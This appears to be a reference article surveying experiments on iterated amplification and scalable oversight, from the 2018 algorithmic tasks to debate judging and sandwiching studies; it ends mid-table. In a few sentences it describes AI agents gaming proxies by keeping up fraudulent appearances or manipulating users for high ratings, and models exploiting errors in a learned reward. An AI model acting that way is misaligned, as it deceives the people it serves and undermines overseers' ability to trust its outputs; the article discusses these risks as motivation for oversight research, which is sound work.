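# Machine learning implementations of iterated amplification

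## What iterated amplification is and what an experiment on it has to build

Iterated amplification is a method for training a machine-learning model on tasks that no person can demonstrate or grade alone. A person, the overseer, answers hard questions with help from several copies of the model. The developers train the model on those answers, the overseer uses the improved copies to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) first implemented the method with learned models in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Some later authors call it iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) still describes it as the 2018 paper did, as a way to get a training signal for a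 hard question by combining answers to easier ones.

### Tasks without a training signal

To train a model, developers need some way to score its outputs or to show it correct ones. For some tasks a program can do this, for example by counting the score in a game of Go or checking that a list of numbers is in order. For others people can do it, by labelling images or judging how well an agent drives. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train models on the remaining tasks, those "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy, designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot perform such a task, or take in enough of it to judge how well an agent performs it. Developers could tell which of two transit systems was better from their long-term results, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive.

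Developers can fall back on a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what they want, but optimizing hard for it can produce behavior they don't want. For example, an agent that learns to maximize user-reported satisfaction may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the same risk for human feedback in general, where people may give high ratings to answers that only look good once AI output exceeds their ability to evaluate it.

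*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of a contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. A lawyer might be able to understand every page, with the difficulty coming only from the number of pages. Dividing up the work looks promising for this kind of difficulty.

### The loop

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that a person can identify smaller components of a given piece of a task and can do very small instances of the task unaided. For example, someone who cannot secure a whole network can still divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, and can tell whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

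The overseer, H, is the person, program or model whose judgement defines a good answer and who coordinates copies of the model. The model, X, is the learned system being trained, which also helps the overseer. Decomposition means splitting a question into subquestions whose answers help to answer it. Amplification means producing a better answer than one call to the model gives, by using more calls, more steps or an overseer's coordination. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the composite system of H and several copies of X. In their version, H receives a question Q and poses a subquestion Q₁, and a copy of X returns an answer A₁. H then poses the next subquestion, and after a fixed number of these exchanges H writes the final answer A.

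Distillation is the other half: training the model to give in one direct call the answer that amplification produced slowly. One amplification step followed by one distillation step makes a round. If Xₙ is the model after n rounds, then

Xₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplifyᴴ(Xₙ)).

The developers train the next model to imitate the answers that the overseer and copies of the current model produce together. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, write this combined answer as Â, with the hat statisticians use for an estimate. The developers train the model as if Â were the correct answer to the question Q, although nobody has confirmed that it is.

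The loop can start from a model that answers at random. At first the model is no help, so the overseer answers questions that are easy enough to answer alone, and the model learns to copy those answers. Once the model can handle simple questions, the overseer can break slightly harder ones into simple pieces for it, and the model then learns the answers to the harder questions. Over time the overseer shifts from answering questions directly to coordinating copies of the model. The scheme leaves several choices open, including which questions to train on, how the overseer uses the copies, and whether the model learns by imitating the amplified answers or by maximizing a reward that the amplified system defines.

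Iterated amplification depends on an overseer with several copies of X being able to outperform a single copy. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is a modest requirement, because the collaboration can be very inefficient. If ten copies together do only "10% better" than one, the model still has something to learn from the difference. The copies can also work one after another, and a manager doesn't have to deal with their careers or rivalries. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), however, in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, call it a strong assumption that people can break every task down into slightly easier ones. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, suggests that this assumption could be false because some problems may need flashes of insight that a tree of people, each working on a part, can't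 reproduce.

### One round of multiplication

Evans and colleagues illustrate the loop with long multiplication, an example they gave for intuition and did not run. The model in the example can already add. Its first training data are very simple products (single digits and multiplication by ten) and human demonstrations of how to split a larger product into smaller ones. By imitating those demonstrations, the model also learns to do the overseer's work of splitting and recombining.

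Suppose that after some rounds the model Xₙ can answer 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 directly, but not yet 384 × 19. The next round runs as follows.

| Step | Input | Output | New training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the problem | 384 × 19 | 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 | No |
| Direct call to Xₙ | 300 × 19 | 5,700 | No |
| Direct call to Xₙ | 84 × 19 | 1,596 | No |
| Add the results | 5,700 and 1,596 | 7,296 | Yes: 384 × 19 = 7,296 |

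Amplification repeats this for many products of similar difficulty, and distillation trains Xₙ₊₁ on the resulting pairs of question and final answer, without the split or the two partial products. In the next round, 384 × 19 can be a partial product in a harder problem, such as 1,384 × 19.

Distillation saves computation because the loop expands only one level of the tree at a time. Without distillation, 300 × 19 would have to split again into 300 × 10 and 300 × 9, and 84 × 19 into 80 × 19 and 4 × 19, and so on until 384 × 19 had been reduced to six simple products. For large problems, the number of calls needed to build the whole tree can grow exponentially.

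In the same example, if Xₙ returns 1,586 for 84 × 19 instead of 1,596, the sum comes out as 7,286, and that wrong answer becomes a training label. Distillation may also fail when every label is right. Evans and colleagues warned that a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in a single call, and that no model can in general reproduce the result of an exponential tree of calls in one call.

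Later work supports the worry about multiplication. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to multiply two four-digit numbers. Training on questions and correct answers alone gave less than 1% accuracy, and a larger network did no better. The networks learned the outer digits of the product but never the middle ones, which depend on many pairs of input digits at once. Accuracy reached 100% when the training data included the worked steps at first and then dropped them a few at a time. Training on questions and answers alone is close to the distillation step in the table, though a model in the loop would practice on smaller numbers before reaching four-digit ones. A round may therefore fail because of how the developers tried to distill the decomposition, even if the decomposition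 itself is sound. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) still describes multi-digit multiplication as brittle even for frontier models, though the work it cites is from 2019 and 2025.

Models can also learn multiplication over repeated rounds without an overseer to split the problems. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, started with models trained on correct products of up to five digits by five, with the working written out. In each round, a model attempted slightly larger products and then trained on its own attempts. After seven rounds, it got only 13.7% of six-by-six products right. When the researchers instead trained five models in parallel, kept only answers on which at least four agreed, and threw out suspiciously short ones, accuracy was nearly perfect up to nine digits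 by nine at round 31. The gain here has to come from a model generalizing a little past its training data, with voting to catch mistakes. In iterated amplification, by contrast, the label 7,296 follows from two easier answers and a rule for combining them that the overseer endorses.

### HCH, the ideal behind the loop

If the rounds went on forever and every distillation were perfect, the model would approach an idealized system called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a post by Paul Christiano, defines it through a person, Hugh, who can consult a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the same machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who consults a further copy, and so on down an unlimited tree. Hubinger describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, where another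 round changes nothing, and notes that reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. The definition is also incomplete. If Hugh passes questions on without making them smaller, the recursion never ends, and Christiano concedes that many different systems, some of them bad, would then fit the definition.

### Five conditions for an experiment

The method's name is now used more widely than its loop. In *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), Deep Cogito reports training its language models, of 3 to 70 billion parameters, with IDA, which it describes as a strategy "using iterative self-improvement". That phrase would describe the multiplication experiment by Lee and colleagues equally well, along with much other work. To tell such cases apart, this reference uses five conditions of its own, drawn from the 2018 paper, which contains no such list.

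1. Copies of the model help to produce the training target.
2. No external check supplies that target.
3. The developers train the result back into the model.
4. The improved model serves in the next round.
5. The task is beyond the unaided overseer.

An experiment on iterated amplification does not need a human overseer. The 2018 experiments used a hand-written program instead, and Hubinger also allows the model to stand in for the human some of the time.

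When the overseer writes the targets without help from the model, the experiment is ordinary learning from a person's labels or demonstrations. It can show how well a model imitates, but not that the model can help produce targets better than its own answers, which is the central claim of iterated amplification.

An external check is a source of truth outside the model and the overseer, such as an answer key, a unit test, a proof checker or the rules of a game. Christiano and colleagues say the key difference between their method and expert iteration, the family of methods that includes the game-playing program AlphaZero, is that theirs has no external check. The goal is defined only by how the overseer splits questions and weighs the answers, which for a transit system includes value judgements about costs and acceptable risks. If researchers filter the targets with an answer key, the model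 can succeed despite a poor decomposition, so success no longer shows that the overseer's judgement was enough to define the task. Researchers may still use a key to measure accuracy afterwards. They may also take the answers to the smallest pieces from a reliable source, as with the single-digit products above, because the condition applies to the targets for harder questions.

Without distillation, the system improves its answers by making more model calls for each question. An experiment on such a system can still be informative because it tests whether decomposition helps at all. Hubinger is cautious about assuming that it does, as are Evans and colleagues. But the system still needs the full tree of calls for every answer, and the experiment doesn't show whether a single call could replace the tree. It also misses any change that distillation makes to how the model solves problems. Christiano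 and colleagues expect the trained model to discard the decomposition and perhaps to learn heuristics that treat the problem as a whole, so the final model may use a procedure that no overseer has examined.

A single round shows only that the overseer and the copies beat one copy once. The gains might stop there, or errors might build up. In a simple case, every question needs two subanswers, any wrong subanswer spoils the result, errors are independent and distillation copies perfectly. A model that starts at 99% accuracy on the easiest questions would then reach about 98% on questions one level harder after one round, and 0.99³², or about 72%, on questions five levels harder after five rounds. Real training could do better if the model smooths over scattered errors in its labels, or worse if each distillation loses some accuracy. Finding out which happens requires feeding the improved model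 back in and running the loop again.

The hardest requirement to meet genuinely is that the task be beyond the unaided overseer. If the overseer could answer directly, ordinary labels would be enough and the copies would only be a convenience. Yet researchers need correct answers to score an experiment, and nobody has them for the tasks that motivate the method. The 2018 experiments avoided this problem by using puzzles that a program can solve, whose solutions, as OpenAI put it, "we pretend we don't know". An experiment with an artificially limited overseer can show that the loop trains a model to do more than the overseer could alone. It gives no evidence that people can break a transit plan or a network's defences into useful pieces, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results.

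## The 2018 experiments on algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five tasks, using a different hand-written program as H for each. X never trained on the correct answers. For comparison, they trained another model on those answers with ordinary supervised learning. In its post on the work, OpenAI said the aim was to match supervised learning with less information, not to surpass it.

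### The five tasks

In every task, X receives a context, which is a set of facts such as the edges of a graph, and answers questions about it. H does not see the context but can ask X subquestions, or ask a primitive question about a single fact, such as whether an edge runs from one vertex to another. Primitive questions bypass X and always return the correct answer, so the amplified answers can incorporate true facts about the context even before X has learned anything.

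| Task | Context at full size | Question | How H splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation σ of 64 elements | Where does x end up after k applications of σ? | Apply half the power twice, and look up one more step if k is odd |
| Sequential assignments | A table for a function f, and 64 definitions such as x := 3 or x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | Look up the definition of x, ask for y and z, then look up f(y, z) |
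| Wildcard search | A function on six-digit binary strings, with values −1, 0 and 1 | What is the sum of the function over all strings that match `0**1**`? | Put 0 and then 1 in place of the first wildcard, and add the two sums |
| Shortest path | A directed graph with 64 vertices and 128 edges | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first vertex on the path, ask for the distance from there, and add one |
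| Union find | 64 vertices in eight separate trees, with one labelled vertex in each tree | What is the label in the tree that contains x? | Ask for a vertex on the way to the label, then ask the same question about that vertex |

The main text of the 2018 paper describes union find more simply, as finding the root of a tree. The table above follows the fuller description in the paper's appendix.

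Applying any of these splits recursively to the end is inefficient. A pattern with six wildcards leads to 64 separate lookups. In sequential assignments, the recursion recomputes a variable every time another definition refers to it.

For permutation powering, sequential assignments and wildcard search, each subquestion is smaller or closer to the known facts than the question it came from, but this does not hold for every subquestion in shortest path. To find the distance from x to y, H first checks for a direct edge and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise it asks X for the first vertex z on the path. If z is not a neighbour of x, X must be wrong, and H returns "?", a special answer for inconsistent or inconclusive results. If z is a neighbour, H asks X for the distance from z to y and adds 1.

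When the question is which vertex comes first on the path, H asks X the same question. It gets a second candidate by either asking X again or taking a random neighbour of x. If only one candidate is a neighbour of x, H returns that one. If both are, H asks X about their distances and returns the closer one. If neither is, H returns a random neighbour. H improves on X's answer by testing it against an alternative, rather than by breaking the question into easier pieces. This resembles expert iteration, but with X's own distance estimates in place of an external score. At the start, X's guesses will mostly fail the neighbour test, so X learns from random neighbours. These have a fair chance of being right because a vertex has only two outgoing edges on average.

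### Permutation powering with k = 13

A permutation sends each element of a set to an element of the same set, with no two going to the same place. The expression σᵏ(x) means the element reached from x by applying σ k times. H splits even and odd powers by these rules:

σ²ʲ(x) = σʲ(σʲ(x))

σ²ʲ⁺¹(x) = σ(σʲ(σʲ(x)))

Because 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, the thirteenth power σ¹³(x) can be written as σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))). For example, σ might permute eight elements in a single cycle, 1 → 5 → 2 → 7 → 3 → 8 → 4 → 6 → 1. To find where 1 ends up after thirteen steps, H goes through the following exchange.

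| Subquestion | Source of the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| σ⁶(1) | X | 4 |
| σ⁶(4) | X | 3 |
| σ(3) | Lookup | 8 |

The training pair for X contains only the question σ¹³(1) and the answer 8, not the sixth powers or the lookup. H had to ask for the two sixth powers one after the other, because the second call takes the first call's output as its input.

Without X, H would have to work through the whole tree to compute σ¹³. The two sixth powers would each split into two cubes, and each cube would take three lookups. With the extra single step, that makes thirteen lookups, the same number as following the permutation one step at a time. The single training step needs only two calls to X and one lookup, but it works only if X has already learned the sixth power. The training step for σ⁶³ also needs two calls and one lookup.

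A mistake in exactly one of the two calls always makes the final answer wrong. For example, if X wrongly gives 7 for σ⁶(1) and then answers correctly for σ⁶(7), the result must be wrong because a permutation never sends two elements to the same place. H has no check here like the neighbour test in the shortest path task, so it passes the wrong answer on as a training label.

Christiano and colleagues also had to make sure X was trained on the sixth power before it was needed. They drew the exponent equally often from each of five ranges: 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63. Halving a number in one range gives a number in the range below, so nearly every question H might ask X was also common in training.

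### Four processes at once

The rounds described earlier are easiest to picture one at a time, with amplification finishing before distillation starts. The 2018 implementation ran everything in parallel, as four processes:

1. H answers sampled questions with help from X. The system records every decision that H makes, including each subquestion and the final answer.
2. A second network, H′, trains on these records to predict H's decisions.
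3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with help from X. The system keeps only the questions and final answers.
4. X trains on those pairs of question and answer.

Christiano and colleagues call H′ the human predictor, although in these experiments it imitated a program. Its purpose is to reduce H's work. A person could not decompose each of the millions of training questions, but might decompose enough of them for a network to learn how to split questions and combine answers. The input to H′ is the sequence of questions and answers so far, and it never sees the context either.

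H′ cannot finish training before X begins, because it has to predict, among other things, how H reacts to X's answers. Those answers are random early in training and mostly right later, so H may return "?" at first and a number later. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept collecting decisions from H and updating H′ throughout the run.

The copy of X that helps H′ uses an average of X's recent weights, taken over about 1,000 batches of training data. X learns from answers it helped to produce, so without averaging, a bad update could immediately affect its training data. Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, uses a slowly changing "target network" for the same purpose. Early experiments suggested that averaging made training more stable, and it did not slow learning much. A full run lasted between 100,000 and 200,000 batches, so the helper improved gradually throughout,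 and the experiments have no definite number of rounds.

### Reading the context once

X is a Transformer with two parts. The first has six layers and turns each fact in the context into a vector of 512 numbers. The second has three layers and uses those vectors to answer questions. Questions do not interact with each other, so the network can answer a batch of them about one context. It can also reuse the vectors for all the subquestions that come up during amplification. Christiano and colleagues estimate that this made training about ten times faster.

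The inputs are very small by present standards. A context contains between 8 and 128 facts, and the vocabulary has 10 to 30 symbols. Each element is named by a pair of letters, so eight letters are enough to name 64 elements, and a fact such as σ(x) = y takes four letters. The network is not given the order of the facts, because the order carries no meaning. When it writes an answer, it can choose a symbol from its vocabulary or copy one from the context.

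### The curriculum

Training started with problems of size 8, such as permutations of eight elements, and worked up to size 64. The maximum size increased whenever X reached 85% accuracy. Half of the training problems were of the current maximum size, and most of the rest were smaller.

The 85% refers to agreement with the answers that H′ and X had produced together, so the curriculum did not require known correct answers, but it also could not detect errors that X had learned to reproduce. Christiano and colleagues excluded "?" from this measure because X could easily learn to predict "?" without learning the task.

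Supervised learning also needed a curriculum, even with correct answers for every question, so the need for one is not specific to iterated amplification. Later theory makes this less surprising. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a related task, in which a network must apply k permutations from its input alternately with k hidden ones that it has to learn. They proved that a broad class of learning methods, often used as a stand-in for gradient descent, needs data or computation that grows exponentially with k if it trains only on full-length problems. If the training data also includes shorter compositions, gradient descent on a suitable Transformer can learn the task with data and computation that grow only polynomially, whether the easy examples come first or all lengths are mixed together.

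The 2018 task has one permutation and nothing hidden, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But the five ranges of exponents gave its training data a similar mixture of short and long compositions. The choice of questions, which was the same for the supervised model, may therefore partly explain the success in learning σ⁶³.

### Results

X learned all five tasks, with at most a modest slowdown relative to supervised learning. Christiano and colleagues measured this on new problems, a third of them at size 8, a third at size 64 and the rest spread evenly between those sizes.

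The two methods differed most in how much they needed from an expert. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct examples. Iterated amplification used 6,000 calls to H for sequential assignments, 7,000 for permutation powering, 10,000 for wildcard search, 20,000 for union find and 24,000 for shortest path. The last two tasks had the most complicated decompositions.

X needed slightly more training steps than the supervised model, so it did not learn from less data. H′ generated the examples for those steps. A full-size batch held 50 contexts with 64 or 128 questions each, so 100,000 such batches would contain at least 320 million questions. Each question-answer pair was used about ten times, which implies about 32 million different pairs. The method saved expert labels by replacing them with machine-made ones, but this required more computation. Each amplified answer took between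 three and ten calls to both X and H′. Because each answer was used about ten times, generating the examples took roughly as much computation as training on them, and the total computation per question doubled. Christiano and colleagues generated the data on a parallel machine, so training took no longer in real time.

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" predicts that the saving in expert effort will carry over to realistic tasks, because splitting a task with help from X is "strictly easier" than solving it without X. It also predicts that H′ would need far more examples on such tasks and might have to be a high-quality language model. The argument about the saving concerns how hard the work is for H, but the number of examples H′ needs depends on how hard H is to imitate. A program that halves an exponent does the same thing every time, whereas a person who splits up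 a transit plan may do it differently for each city, and H′ would have to learn when to use each approach.

### Accuracy at each depth

For permutation powering, Christiano and colleagues also tracked accuracy separately for each depth of recursion. Squares and cubes have depth 1, since H can answer them by lookup alone. Powers from 4 to 7 have depth 2, those from 8 to 15 have depth 3, and so on up to depth 5 for powers from 32 to 63. During training, the accuracies fell in a regular order:

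Amplify at depth 1 > X at depth 1 > Amplify at depth 2 > X at depth 2 > …

At depth 1, the amplified system's accuracy quickly rose to 100%, and X, which was learning to copy its answers, lagged slightly behind. At depth 2, the amplified system needed several correct depth-1 answers from X, so it was slightly less accurate than X was at depth 1, and X was less accurate still at depth 2. For example, computing σ¹³, which has depth 3, requires correct answers to both calls for the sixth power. As X gets better at sixth powers, its training labels for the thirteenth power improve too, so accuracy spreads from shallow questions to deep ones. Each increase in problem size temporarily lowered accuracy, which gave the curves a sawtooth shape.

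Christiano and colleagues say that X always scores lower than the amplified system because X is learning to imitate that system. But X might not score lower if it smooths over scattered errors in its labels. Later replications with an error-prone overseer examined this possibility.

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, give a general bound on the error rate of labels made by combining a model's subanswers. If ε is the chance that the model gets at least one subanswer wrong, and ξ is the chance that the combining rule gives a wrong result even when every subanswer is right, then the labels' error rate is at most ε + ξ. In permutation powering, the halving rule is exact, so ξ is zero. Two calls that are each wrong 5% of the time can therefore make at most 10% of labels wrong, whether or not the errors are independent. The combined labels are more accurate than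 the model's direct answers whenever ε + ξ is smaller than the direct answers' error rate.

The experiments used small Transformers with 14.2 million parameters and a supplied decomposition for each task. In one task, the model had to find a route through a grid of rooms, and the system built routes for larger grids by joining the model's routes for single rooms. Over twelve rounds, the grids grew to thirteen rooms. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms finished with an average of 80.9% on the larger grids, while one that began with 79.9% finished with 19.4%. When the models instead trained on their own direct attempts at the larger grids, they improved little or not at all.

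The 2018 experiments avoided this kind of weak start, even though X began with random answers. Every chain of subquestions in permutation powering ends in lookups that are always correct, and X returned to these lookups with each new batch of squares and cubes. When people have to answer the smallest questions themselves, some of those answers will also be wrong.

### Why X need not follow H's decomposition

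Distillation discards the decomposition, so no training example shows how σ¹³ reduces to thirteen lookups. Nothing in X's architecture makes it call itself or halve an exponent, and any procedure that gives the right answers satisfies the training objective.

For instance, a network could work out the powers σ², σ⁴ and σ⁸ for every element while it reads the context. It could then find σ¹³(x) with three jumps, since 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, without using σ⁶. A Transformer can do something like this. Wang and colleagues show how to build one for their task in which each layer joins two jumps of equal length into one twice as long, so a composition of length 64 takes seven layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) reports the same pattern in trained models that had to follow a chain of pointers through their input. Adding one layer roughly doubled the number of steps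 a model could learn to follow. Some models did better than their depth should allow, possibly by memorizing more of the input instead of doubling.

Christiano and colleagues report no study of what their trained networks did internally. The closest evidence is in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, for which Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to predict the order of a few objects after a sequence of rearrangements. They examined the models' internal activations and overwrote some of them to see which ones affected the answer. They found no sign that any model updated the order after each rearrangement, which is the obvious method. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs of pairs. Others first worked out whether the whole sequence amounted to an even or an odd number of swaps, which rules out some of the possible orders, and then combined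 the rearrangements to find the answer.

Chance largely determined which of the two methods a model learned, and the method sometimes made a large difference to accuracy on long sequences. If the same can happen in iterated amplification, two training runs with the same H could produce models that agree on familiar questions but differ on new ones. The developers could not work out which model they had just from knowing that H splits questions sensibly.

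Christiano and colleagues consider it an advantage that the model does not have to solve a problem part by part. People can often divide an interesting problem into parts, but solving the parts separately may be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

### Four simplifications

Christiano and colleagues list four ways in which these experiments were simpler than the intended use, one of which is that a program took the place of the human. OpenAI explained that using people would have introduced complications and that it planned to do so later. This leaves open whether people can decompose real tasks and whether H′ could learn the messy decompositions they would produce. The program's decompositions were also logically sound, which real ones may not be. Shin and colleagues tried an unsound rule for addition that split long numbers into blocks, had the model add each pair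 of blocks, and wrote the sums side by side. The rule fails whenever a digit carries from one block to the next. Accuracy rose and then fell as the wrong labels built up. Removing the cases where the rule failed fixed the problem, but the researchers could do that only because they knew which cases those were.

The puzzles also have known answers, so the experiments don't cover the case where nobody can check whether training has worked. Christiano and colleagues used these answers not only to score the trained models but also to run early experiments with supervised learning, and they chose the learning rate and some details of the network based on those experiments. Developers training a model to plan a transit system couldn't run such experiments, at least not on the full task.

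X learned by imitating amplified answers. For many important uses, Christiano and colleagues expect instead to learn a reward function from the amplified system and train X to maximize it. This is a harder test of the overseer, because a model trained to maximize a reward may learn to give answers that the reward function wrongly rates highly, while a model trained to imitate picks up the errors in its labels. None of the five tasks used a reward, so the experiments give no evidence about how well an amplified overseer would work in that setting.

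Finally, the researchers could write down a suitable set of training questions in advance. The set has to include the questions that developers care about and all the subquestions that H may ask while answering them. It also affects how the model divides its capacity among the questions. For permutation powering, five ranges of exponents were enough. For a transit system, developers might start with a few questions they care about, then have to work out what else to include as the subquestions multiplied.

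Shin and colleagues measured how much a gap in the training questions can lower a model's score. They trained a two-billion-parameter language model on 119 text-processing commands, one at a time and then in combinations. They left 30 of the commands out of the combinations but kept training the model on them individually. On new combinations of two to six commands, the model scored 88% when all the commands had appeared in combinations during training, 73% when one had not, and 46% when none had.

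## Programs and models standing in for the human overseer

People are slow overseers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, paid raters who judged the accuracy of statements with various kinds of AI help averaged 14.2 ratings an hour. At that rate, ten experiments, each with about 72 raters giving about 36 ratings apiece, would have taken about 1,800 hours. The 2018 method needs tens of millions of amplified answers, so researchers use a program or a model in the person's place for most or all of the work. The choice of stand-in affects what an experiment can show about human oversight.

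Researchers can use a hand-written program, such as H in the 2018 experiments, to easily measure how fast accuracy spreads and how much is lost in distillation. But the program leaves out almost everything that makes human oversight difficult. It makes no careless mistakes, it can't be persuaded to give a wrong answer, and each of its puzzles has one right answer, so it never has to resolve unclear values.

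A network trained to imitate the overseer, such as H′, makes mistakes. Researchers can use it to measure how many of the overseer's decisions they need to record before the network can take over. Imitation works only if the overseer is consistent enough to predict. If a person splits the same question differently on different days, the network can at best learn a mixture of those splits. It may also fail on unfamiliar questions that the person would have handled well.

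A language model prompted to play the human can handle questions in ordinary language, which nobody has written a program to decompose. Researchers can give it the same question under dozens of conditions, or swap in a weaker or stronger model to see how much the overseer's ability matters. The model can make mistakes, contradict itself and accept bad arguments, and the experiment assumes that it does so in roughly the same cases as a person would. These experiments mostly leave out the problem of unclear human values, because the prompt or a list of written principles sets the standard in advance, and many use questions with an answer key.

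### Adding errors to the 2018 experiments

Richard Möhn, an independent researcher with funding from Christiano, set out to add overseer failures to the 2018 code. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, he asks when amplification raises or lowers the failure rate. If it tends to raise the rate, the loop may need a separate step to make answers more reliable, such as a vote among several copies.

Shin and colleagues' bound implies that up to 7% of the labels for thirteenth powers could be wrong if X gets each of its two sixth powers wrong 2% of the time and the overseer makes a mistake 3% of the time when combining them. To keep its failure rate at 2%, X has to become more reliable than the system that trains it.

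Möhn saw this kind of improvement in a small test, described in *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* (SupAmp is his name for the 2018 system). He reports that X learned to be more reliable than its overseer, by which he means the combination of H′ and X that produced the training answers. He used little data and short training runs on a local machine so that he could understand the code and fix mistakes quickly.

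The improvement probably depends on the errors being random. A network that rarely sees the same question twice has to learn a rule, and random errors don't follow one. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the right answer is still the most likely label for each question, so a network that gives the most likely answer can be right more than 90% of the time. If the overseer always made errors on odd exponents, X would learn them as part of the rule, as happened with the faulty addition rule that Shin and colleagues tried.

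Möhn wrote that his set-up yielded few insights. Apart from this one result, which he called encouraging, his findings either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his own mistakes.

Möhn had also planned a version with reinforcement learning, the harder test that the 2018 experiments left out. The errors that X learned to exploit in that version would no longer be scattered. He apparently never ran it. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he explains that Christiano's funding covered nine months up to January 2020 and that two other funds then rejected his applications. His timeline lists analyses, adapted code and experiments up to February 2020, but no reinforcement-learning system.

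### Three projects proposed in 2019

The 2018 experiments used a new program and a new model for each puzzle. Evans and colleagues proposed three projects in which a single model would learn many kinds of decomposition.

Their mathematics project would have applied the loop to school problems. For example, given g(y) = y − 2 and f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³, the task might be to find the derivative of f at x = 1. The model could expand f to 3x³ + x² − 2x, differentiate to get 9x² + 2x − 2, and substitute x = 1 to get 9. Evans and colleagues suggested a dataset of computer-generated problems on which an ordinary Transformer had scored 76%, or 50% when quantities in the problems fell outside its training range. They hoped amplification would help most with these out-of-range problems. The program had built the problems from simpler pieces, so running it in reverse might supply the first decompositions,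 with people providing later ones. Evans and colleagues doubted that people's usual way of solving problems would give the most useful decompositions, so part of the research would be to find out which ones help and to train experts to produce them.

For the project on program interpretation, they proposed training a model on execution traces, which record how each procedure in a computer program calls smaller ones. The overseer would still be a program, but the model would have to learn to split problems up as well as answer them. They expected distillation errors to be larger on unfamiliar inputs and to cause problems during the rounds and afterwards.

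The project on adaptive computation would have let the system choose between one fast call to the distilled model and a slower amplified answer that used a limited number of calls. If the model could predict when its fast answer was likely to be wrong, the system could use the slow procedure only for those questions. During training, this would also avoid amplifying questions the model already answered perfectly.

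Evans and colleagues were not working on any of these projects as of June 2019, and published them to find collaborators. It is unclear whether anyone carried them out as planned. The 2026 experiments by Shin and colleagues come close to the mathematics project, but Shin and colleagues supply the decomposition for each task, whereas Evans and colleagues wanted one model to learn many decompositions.

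### Weak models judging stronger ones

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models in place of human judges. They mainly wanted to test debate, in which two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. They compared it with consultancy, in which a single copy argues for one answer and the judge can question it, and with the judge answering alone.

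Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and four models judged them: Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro (about equal), and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The nine tasks, with 128 two-choice questions each, covered reading, mathematics, logic, general knowledge and images. The study took about five million model calls, far more than researchers could ask of people.

Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancy on every type of task. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favoured debate, because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate did less well when compared with a judge answering alone. When only the debaters could read the relevant article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but every judge was more accurate when it read the article itself than when it judged a debate. On text questions where judge and debaters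 had the same information, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and the other two judges did worse than they had alone.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a consultant that argued for the answer it would have given if asked directly. On text questions without an article, this answer was right 84% of the time, and the judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. A judge that always agreed would produce labels with the same accuracy, so training on them would only reinforce the strong model's existing answers. When another copy of the strong model argued the opposite side, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones.

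Some of these results may come from quirks of the judges. Asking them to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. They often favoured the answer in a particular position. The Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its ability would suggest, perhaps because they favour text from their own family of models. Kenton and colleagues had no human judges for comparison, and they consider it a key uncertainty whether people could follow and judge the arguments of superhuman AI. They didn't train any model on the judgements, so the study has no distillation step.

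### Sandwiching

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used people as overseers, in a design called sandwiching that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model, and the experts check the results only at the end. The task is therefore too hard for the non-experts alone, but the experts can still score the results.

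Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants talk to the 52-billion-parameter model but not retrain it, and by replacing the experts with an answer key. Five people answered 100 exam questions from MMLU, a test that covers many school and professional subjects. Another five answered 100 questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. The results below exclude one person from each group.

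| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, direct answer | 57.2 | 59.2 |
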